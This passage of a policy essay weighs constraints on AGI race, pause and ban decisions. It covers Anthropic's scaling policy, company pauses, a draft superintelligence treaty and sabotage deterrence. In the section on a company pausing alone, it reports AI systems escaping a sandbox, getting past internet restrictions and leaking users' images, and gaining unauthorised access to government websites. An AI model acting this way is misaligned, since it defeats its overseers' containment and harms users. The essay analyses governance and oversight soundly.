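The rule for ending a pause therefore matters. If every major power has to agree to lift it, one mistaken government can keep it in force for ever. If it lapses unless they renew it, a trade dispute could end it at a dangerous moment. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe, and strong public support. These aims are sensible, but governments would have to agree on how to measure them. It might be better to name the safety tests in advance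 and vote every few years on whether they are still the right ones. As Bostrom notes, tests are useful only if the people in charge act on the results.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defends a halt that could last for decades, although it would start with less demanding steps and add stricter ones as political support grew. In the less drastic scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China make a verified deal to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade designed to keep "the whole thing reversible". An expected date makes it harder to prolong a pause indefinitely, but it would be foolish to keep to that date if the tests were failing.

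A single developer may not be able to keep the option open. Standard theory predicts that competitors will wait when the results of their research are very uncertain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which the fear of coming second outweighs the reasons to wait, so both sides deploy even though each expects to lose by doing so. The paper calls this the "suicide region" and argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to help because they don't change the rewards. If one laboratory waits, its rival may deploy instead.

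Reversibility therefore binds governments more tightly than it binds one developer, because governments can restrain several developers at once. But a developer can still plan how it would stop racing. Saunders wants every racer to write down when it would stop, for example once its lead is large enough, and how. He thinks it unrealistic for a laboratory to send everyone home, and suggests that it make its existing models more reliable instead of more intelligent.

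### Fingerprints on the future

Even a launch that kills nobody can make the decision final, if whoever controls the AGI uses it to settle how everyone will live from then on. Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, argues against using AGI this way. He would prefer that a competent worldwide collaboration manage AGI, but doesn't think we have one. He therefore expects that a small group will have to end the danger with a pivotal act, and insists that the group must not also decide what the long-run future looks like.

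If the Romans had been able to fix their morality for all time, we would presumably still have slavery and gladiators. Soares thinks any modern company or country that fixed its own values would be making the same mistake. He thinks it should instead stop the world from destroying itself, avoid all other lasting decisions, and leave the rest to some process in which people can go on learning. He would prefer a short period of reflection if that were enough.

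Soares accepts much of the licence, but he also accepts a constraint on it. The constraint limits only what the group does with its power, and leaves it free to take that power. A company that had disabled every rival would already have decided who may build AGI, and everyone else would have to trust its promise to hand over the remaining decisions, much as citizens have to trust generals who seize power and promise elections. Soares is hopeful partly because the researchers he knows care about fairness and moral progress, and partly because he thinks a group competent enough to succeed would probably be sane enough to let go of its power. He may be right, but outsiders can't verify it, and the researchers he knows may not be the first to succeed.

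A commenter preferred that states reach an agreement before anyone deployed AGI. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, replied that there might be only one to five years between AI that matches the best human scientists and AI that they can no longer match, which would leave no time for decades of consensus-building. The commenter answered that arms control has sometimes been quick. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968 and states signed the treaty in 1972, while the New START nuclear treaty took about two years. Based on those precedents, five years might be enough, but one year probably wouldn't be. If there is time for a treaty, the small group can't claim that nobody else could have acted.

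### The constraints together

The table summarises the seven constraints.

| Constraint | Main ground | Same for racing and stopping? | Main cost | What survives when every option is risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the decision and reasons | Outcomes and authority | Yes | Secrecy | Reasons, though not always methods |
| Independent check | Outcomes | Yes | Time and some secrecy | A check of the facts, though not a measurement of *p* |
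| Notice and a hearing | Authority | Yes | Time, and opponents may move first | A minimum that doesn't give permission |
| No deception or force | Authority | No: a ban needs force | Surprise | A rule against lies and private force |
| Leave the decision open | Outcomes and authority | No: it favours a pause over a launch or a permanent ban | Deaths during the delay | Most of it, if the pause has a workable way to end |
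| Compensate or share | Authority, through fairness | No: extinction leaves nobody to pay | Money | A duty to cover smaller losses |
| Answer for it afterwards | Outcomes and authority | No: a lethal launch leaves no judge | Little | A duty that covers bans and the steps before a launch |

Whichever option it chooses, an actor can publish its reasons, submit to a check and hear objections. The argument against requiring unanimous consent therefore doesn't rule out these requirements. The other constraints are less neutral between options, but each can be satisfied in at least some cases.

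### When an emergency suspends a rule

Sometimes there is no time for a hearing, but governments have often claimed this falsely, and lawyers have written rules for such claims. UN ECOSOC's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation* explain when a state may suspend some of the civil and political rights it has promised by treaty to respect. Under the principles, the state must face an "exceptional and actual or imminent danger" that threatens the life of the nation, and ordinary measures must be inadequate. Its measures may be only as severe, long and geographically wide as strictly necessary, and it must restore the rights as soon as it can.

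Similar conditions would suit AGI. An actor could skip a constraint only if the danger is imminent and no slower alternative would work. The actor would have to use the least intrusive means, set a time limit, and submit to later review by someone else.

Suppose an inspector learns on Friday night that a laboratory will launch a dangerous AGI on Sunday, and no court sits until Monday. She cuts the power to the laboratory's data centre until Monday morning, when a judge will hear both sides. She has skipped the hearing, but she meets all five conditions. If she bombed the data centre instead, she would fail at least two of them, because the damage would be far greater than necessary and would last long after Monday.

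Suppose a developer learns that its rival will launch an AGI on Sunday, and launches its own on Saturday. The danger may be imminent, but the developer could have called the inspector. Saunders wants racers to seriously attempt alternatives such as negotiation, even if they seem unlikely to succeed, and a developer that never tried any can't claim it had no alternative. The developer also can't limit a launch to 48 hours, and there will be no review if the launch goes badly.

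The conditions sometimes favour going ahead. If a new plague were about to kill 100 million people, a government might let a laboratory use an untested AGI to design a vaccine without the usual hearings. The least intrusive means would be to run the AGI in a sealed facility, for this task only, and then switch it off. Ordinary disease kills enormous numbers of people every day, but it is harder to treat as an emergency because it isn't exceptional. It has existed throughout history, so counting it as an emergency would suspend the rules permanently.

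International law has a related excuse called necessity. The *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allow a state to break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the international community, and human survival is surely one of those. A state also can't use the excuse if it contributed to the emergency. By the same standard, a developer that has been racing for years can't cite the race as an emergency that permits it to launch.

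### Who declares the emergency

The danger has to be imminent, but somebody has to decide whether it is. If the actor decides alone, it can act on its own estimate, just as it could before the conditions existed. The managers will call every month of delay an emergency because people are dying, and the officials will call every large training run an emergency too.

*Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* warns that the legal excuse of necessity carries a high risk of abuse, because a state can use it against states that have done nothing wrong. An official commentary on the rule says that the excuse "will only rarely be available".

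We can't forbid people to declare their own emergencies, because whoever hears an alarm at three in the morning has to act. The Siracusa Principles (UN ECOSOC) let a state proclaim its own emergency, but they require the law to set the procedure beforehand and the state to tell other states immediately which obligations it has suspended and why. The state must also justify what it did, so others don't have to prove that there was no emergency.

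It also helps to limit what an emergency declaration allows. Suppose twenty agencies and laboratories can each declare an emergency, and each does so by mistake about once in ten years, which makes an average of two false emergencies a year. If a declaration allows someone to cut the power to one data centre for two days, about four days of one data centre's computing will be lost each year. If it allows bombing, there will be about two unjustified bombings a year.

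It might be reasonable to let an actor declare its own emergency for a small act that others can undo, and to require someone else's agreement for anything larger. Someone else should also have to approve any extension, because an actor that can renew its own two-day emergency can make it last for years. These limits would not satisfy an actor that is sure only a drastic, irreversible act will save everyone, but that actor's estimate is the one that most needs checking.

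### Overwhelming evidence

Saunders's strictest principle is that nobody should impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". He wants a careful case for each side, independent review, and a wide margin for error. He writes that benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not justify the risk, but benefits ten times as large might, if the actor is confident that its estimates aren't off by a factor of ten.

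In the running example, a launch has a tenfold margin over never building only if *p* is 0.125% or less, a tenth of the break-even point. A permanent ban has a tenfold margin over launching only if *p* is at least 12.5%. Between these figures, the standard permits neither.

A permanent ban fails on the officials' risk estimate of 10%, because its margin is only eight to one. A launch passes on the managers' estimate of 0.1%, with a margin of 12.5 to one. But the managers can hardly be confident that their estimate isn't off by a factor of ten when half of the AI researchers surveyed gave a risk about a hundred times higher.

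A temporary pause comes closest to meeting the standard. If research is certain to expose a lethal system, the five-year pause has a tenfold margin over launching now once *p* reaches 1.25%, a tenth of the value required for a permanent ban. If research has only an even chance of exposing it, *p* must reach about 2.5%. Many informed people accept figures that high, but none has overwhelming evidence for them, so no option, including stopping, clearly meets the standard on present evidence.

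Saunders avoids a stalemate by treating action and inaction differently. He worries more about the harms of acting than those of not acting, because some failures can't be undone. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) similarly places the burden of proof on those who want to build AGI to show that the risks are manageable, rather than on opponents to show that they aren't, but it doesn't conclude that AGI should be prohibited.

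It is fair to require overwhelming evidence from a developer before it launches, because the developer can comply for now by not launching. It is less clear what inaction means for a government. If officials must have overwhelming evidence before they pass a law, developers carry on in the meantime with much less. The standard then protects the race, the opposite of what Saunders intends.

Commenters under *Principles for the AGI Race* thought that requiring a project to be ten times safer than its rival would cripple responsible developers. One imagined an American project with an 8% risk of AI taking over and a Chinese project with a 50% risk. Even if independent reviewers had made the estimates, the rule would stop the American project because it would be only about six times safer.

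Saunders replied that he no longer endorsed the tenfold figure for extinction risks. He suggested requiring about a 95% chance that the act does more good than harm, allowing for bias. Taken literally, this would permit a launch with a 4% chance of killing everyone, because it has a 96% chance of turning out well, despite 320 million expected deaths. Presumably he means that the actor should be 95% sure the gamble is worth taking. In the example, the actor would have to be 95% sure that *p* is below 1.25%, and the survey results make such confidence hard to defend.

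Another reader would drop the numbers and ask how many people without a conflict of interest had thought carefully about the decision, how varied they were, and how much they agreed. That reader would be fairly happy for an American project to continue if its safety case were public and researchers around the world thought the system would probably be safe with certain precautions. If the only experts who had studied the case were employees and about ten hand-picked advisers, the reader would wonder whether the project was in the wrong.

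Outsiders can observe most of this, unlike *p*. They can find out who saw the evidence, who paid those people and what they said. A government could apply the same test to its own case for a ban before sending soldiers to a data centre.

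## Testing the constraints on real and proposed AI decisions

Nobody has yet launched an AGI or sent soldiers into a data centre to prevent a launch. But AI companies have claimed the right to continue their work because of their rivals, and have also paused work themselves. Campaigners want states to ban superintelligence by treaty, and some strategists want states to deter one another by threatening sabotage. The table lists answers to the same questions for each decision.

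| Decision | Who decides | Who learns of it in time | Who can check the reasons | Who can object | What people can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer carries on because rivals would | Its managers, sometimes with its board | Its staff; the public later, from reports | Outside reviewers, in some cases | Mainly its staff | The policy, but not a lethal launch |
| A developer pauses its own work | Its managers | Whomever the managers tell | Hardly anyone | Staff and investors | The pause, but not deaths during it |
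| States ban superintelligence by treaty | The governments that sign, above all the United States and China | Everyone | Inspectors and intelligence services | Citizens of democracies that sign; non-members have little say | The ban, if the leading powers agree |
| A state sabotages a rival's project | The leaders of one state | Perhaps nobody | Nobody outside that state | Nobody, until afterwards | Damage to machines, but not deaths or a war |

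### Continuing because rivals would

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. On 24 February 2026 it released a new version without that unconditional promise.

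One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that it had found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The results of a longer laboratory trial were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Another reason was that governments had been slow to act. Anthropic also said that some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

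These reasons explain why Anthropic might have failed to meet its own standard. Anthropic argues for continuing anyway in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

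This is a version of the excuse that someone else will build it anyway, which Carlsmith considers the only viable justification. The excuse is circular when every racer uses it. Anthropic's policy partly guards against that with two promises about models that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

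But suppose five developers are equally advanced, all have adopted this policy, and none can show that its system is safe. Then neither promise applies to any of them, and all five may continue, as in the circular case.

The promise to match careful competitors is also weaker than it looks. Suppose four developers have contained the risk and the fifth has not. If the fifth has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each rival, it will have such evidence about all four only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Otherwise, it may continue with worse precautions than the other four. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a promise applies. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it would judge those cases itself.

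The policy does better on publishing reasons. Anthropic must issue a risk report every three to six months. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company adds little to the risk from everyone else, so it can't hide the total risk by reporting only its own contribution. If the danger from rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and one designated officer decide.

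Independent checking is more limited. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information, though the trust can ask for a review at other times. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. But they receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so the company can decide before they finish, and they cannot block its decision. Employees can report violations anonymously, but the policy gives no hearing to people outside the company who are at risk.

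Anthropic can also rewrite the rules, and it revised them four times between February and July. It could always have revoked the old promise too. A critic can fairly say that a promise is worth little if a company drops it when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic replies that it could have kept the old structure by defining the future safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose. Openly withdrawing the promise seems better than that, but in both cases outsiders can no longer rely on it.

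Anthropic faces mounting criticism from the AI safety community, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Part of the dispute concerns Anthropic's effect on its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company spread to others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and leading others to do the same, which is a bad bargain if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

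Some evidence supports Amodei's side. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's. But Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, whereas the excuse about rivals treats their speed as something the company can't change. When Anthropic relies on that excuse, the policy requires it to discuss, among other things, how its models compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation, but not how much its own progress makes those rivals hurry.

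### A company that pauses alone

In August 2026 OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* traces this pause to several security failures. In one, an agent got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images. Agents had also gained unauthorised access to government websites.

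Anthropic announced a pause on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. It stopped the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said that no security or safety problem had prompted the six-week delay. The company is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its models from theft.

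Neither company needed anyone's permission, because a company that halts its own work puts nobody at new risk and forces nobody to do anything. If permission were required, outsiders could make its staff keep building something the staff thought was dangerous. Patients who hoped for a cure may be disappointed, but most had no claim on the company's future research.

There are exceptions. If hospitals relied on a model to calculate drug doses and its developer switched it off overnight, patients could die. The developer would owe the hospitals notice and time to find a replacement. Anthropic's pause applies to new models, which nobody depends on yet, so it doesn't raise this problem.

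Investors can object to a pause, since they bear some of its cost. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", yet Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. A single day's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that caution is not always ruinous.

The decision to resume needs more scrutiny than the decision to pause, because resuming puts other people at risk. Webtekno reported after 30 November that it was unclear whether OpenAI's September pause had ended. A rival willing to pause for as long as OpenAI did would need to know. OpenAI could have begun its pause without telling anybody, but before it restarts training, it should announce that the pause is ending and explain why.

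A pause in releases can also leave the more dangerous work untouched, because a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. Anthropic will therefore voluntarily wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors. Amodei wants a law that would require every company to wait 60 to 90 days when the new model is much more capable, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

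### When companies pause together

At an OpenAI staff meeting in September, Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Such an agreement would answer the complaint that a laboratory pausing alone only helps reckless rivals. But if every laboratory paused together, a patient could no longer hope that another would find her cure, and the companies would in effect have imposed a ban that no legislature voted for.

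On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each ability threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company suggested measuring ability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. The same standards would apply to everyone, so a laboratory wouldn't fall behind for being careful.

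Diario TI notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. The company's published figures come from its own private code, so nobody outside can reproduce them. The proposal therefore does well on publishing reasons and badly on independent checks. It also gives governments no particular role, although OpenAI says society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed people. If a group of companies set the limit themselves, they would be making that decision for society.

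Amodei's proposed law would let public agencies or licensed outsiders test models and block their training or deployment. This establishes who decides, and it would bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement, but only those within the country's jurisdiction.

### Letting outsiders in

Some outside checking has begun. In September Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had started working with such evaluators. He added that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several leading companies signed with President Trump in September, advocates similar steps across the industry. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could break its promise and turn its evaluators away without breaking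 the law.

An evaluator embedded in an AI company can see much more than a reviewer who gets a finished report. She can notice that a team repeated a failed test until the model passed, which a report might omit. But she may come to like her colleagues, and she depends on the company for her desk and access, both of which could make her less impartial. A good arrangement would let her publish without the company's approval and have someone else pay her.

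State laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says its original policy was meant to encourage such laws, among other things. A published plan gives critics something to hold a company to, but someone still has to audit the company to find out whether its staff are following the plan.

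Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* illustrates the difference. The company had set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. It built an automated system, compared the results with those of the outsiders, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. Although the claim may well be true, Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. An embedded evaluator could usefully have done at least the judging.

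### What the public wants

Public support for the prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence depends partly on the question asked. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling by the institute in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The paper gives neither the question's wording nor the sample size, and the institute was campaigning for the 64%'s position.

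They also say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the finding. In that poll, taken in May 2023, more than two years before the Statement, 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. Someone can believe that and still oppose a ban.

A 2023 YouGov poll found that 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, while about 60% supported a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. More people supported the pause than feared extinction, so some supporters must have had other reasons, such as concern about jobs or fake videos. Supporting the pause therefore doesn't always mean agreeing with the argument about extinction.

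Almost anyone can agree that a technology should be safe first when the question mentions no drawbacks. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether people would support a ban that might delay medical cures by ten years, and whether they would still support it if another country refused to join. They would also have to ask people outside the United States. The existing polls make it hard for a laboratory to claim public support for racing, but they don't show strong, informed support for a ban.

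### A treaty and the countries outside it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty published in November 2025, shows what a prohibition might involve. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the treaty's limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research on better training methods, because these would let developers make more capable AI with the same number of operations.

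An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would act by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that sets the detailed limits. The council could invite other countries to its discussions without giving them a vote, or admit them as full members later.

The arrangement handles emergencies well. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical body could change a limit alone and at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

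The proposal does less well on the test of whether an institution can rule against its founders. The council must approve by consensus any inspection that one country demands of another, so either founder could apparently block an inspection of itself. Smaller members would have no veto, so they couldn't block inspections this way. The founders would still watch each other with their own satellites and spies.

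Countries that didn't join would fare worse, because the treaty would deny them AI chips and the equipment to make them. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the work. The draft also reverses the burden of proof, because anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating" superintelligence. If a country stayed out because it had no vote, and one of its hospitals trained a large model to read scans, members could treat the hospital as a danger to humanity without having to show what it intended.

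The drafters have a serious reason for being strict. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pact between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. A treaty that any country could ignore would not prevent superintelligence. This shows that the limits must apply to everyone, but not that two governments should set them. The treaty could give non-members a hearing before it cut off their chips, and reserve some council seats for countries with no AI industry, without weakening the limits.

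Either founder could also keep the halt in force forever by blocking any change that would loosen the limits. The drafters leave the conditions for ending the halt open to debate, but suggest as a condition that a field of safety research exist with years of proven success.

### When states would keep to a ban

The usual objection to such a treaty is that states would cheat, because each does better by racing no matter what the other does. Roussel and colleagues use game theory to argue that this isn't always true. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

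In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If one wins safely, it gets 1 and the other gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if the winner takes everything. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it raced, and no chance if it paused. If it loses control, both states lose *C*.

Suppose the two states are equally advanced and the winner takes everything. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning and expects 0.5. Under one of the paper's settings, a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time, so it expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). Racing is then better than pausing only if *C* is below about 1.6. If the rival is already racing, pausing is better only if *C* is above about 8.9. The limits in the table follow from the paper's formulas.

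| Two equally advanced states | Both race if *C* is below | Each pauses if it expects the other to | Both pause regardless if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Same, but with more uncertainty about the technology | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the winner's gain | 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 5.9 |

In the middle column's range, both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but whether both pause depends on what each believes the other is doing. Inspectors can change that belief, which is a practical reason for outside checks. A government that accepts the 15% figure and thinks extinction is more than nine times as bad as victory is good should pause even without inspectors.

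However, the model makes a moratorium look better by assuming that states that "pause" are still heading for superintelligence, and that whichever gets there first does so in perfect safety. These assumptions describe a slow, careful race better than a ban lasting decades. Suppose instead that a ban leaves both states with nothing, and that a state that cheats is certain to win. Cheating then yields 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is above zero until *C* reaches about 5.7. A long ban therefore needs much more fear, or much better inspection, than a short pause.

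Roussel and colleagues argue that fear is growing, citing open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. In its account of early 2026, however, Anthropic found that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, which suggests otherwise. Later that year the United States and China agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. The agreement may reflect growing trust between them, but it falls far short of a treaty with inspectors.

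### Sabotaging a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose something closer to nuclear deterrence. States would threaten to sabotage any AI project that came too close to giving a rival dominance. If the threat worked, no state would have to carry it out. Roussel and colleagues cite the proposal as one mechanism that could lead two states to pause together.

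Their model shows how a threat of sabotage might lead a rival to pause. Suppose one state is well ahead and would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused. It has more to lose from an accident, so it pauses once *C* is above about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The weaker state has a chance to overtake, so it keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. If the leader threatens to sabotage a racing rival and would succeed half the time, the weaker state instead pauses once *C* reaches about 1.5, so it pauses in nearly every case where the leader does.

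This result depends on the leader sabotaging the rival only when the rival races. If it mistakenly sabotaged a pausing rival just as often, pausing would offer no protection, and the limit would return to 3.6. Such mistakes are likely, because a dangerous training run can look much like a harmless one from outside. Suppose a state watches 50 foreign data centres, one of which houses a dangerous project. It recognises a dangerous project 90% of the time and mistakes a harmless one for it 5% of the time. On average it will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms will be false.

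Luban's objections to preventive war also apply here. If a state hides its data centres for fear of sabotage, later warnings about AGI projects become less reliable. The threatening state also decides alone what counts as too close to AGI. It could at least publish its red line, so that rivals know what to avoid, and limit itself to measures that interrupt a project without killing anyone.

The draft treaty also allows members to disrupt a project, but it puts diplomacy and sanctions first and includes a process for settling disputes. The same attack on the data centre would have more authority if a rival had refused inspection under rules announced years before. The leader would also make fewer mistakes, because inspectors who had visited the other 49 data centres could have told it that those sites were harmless.
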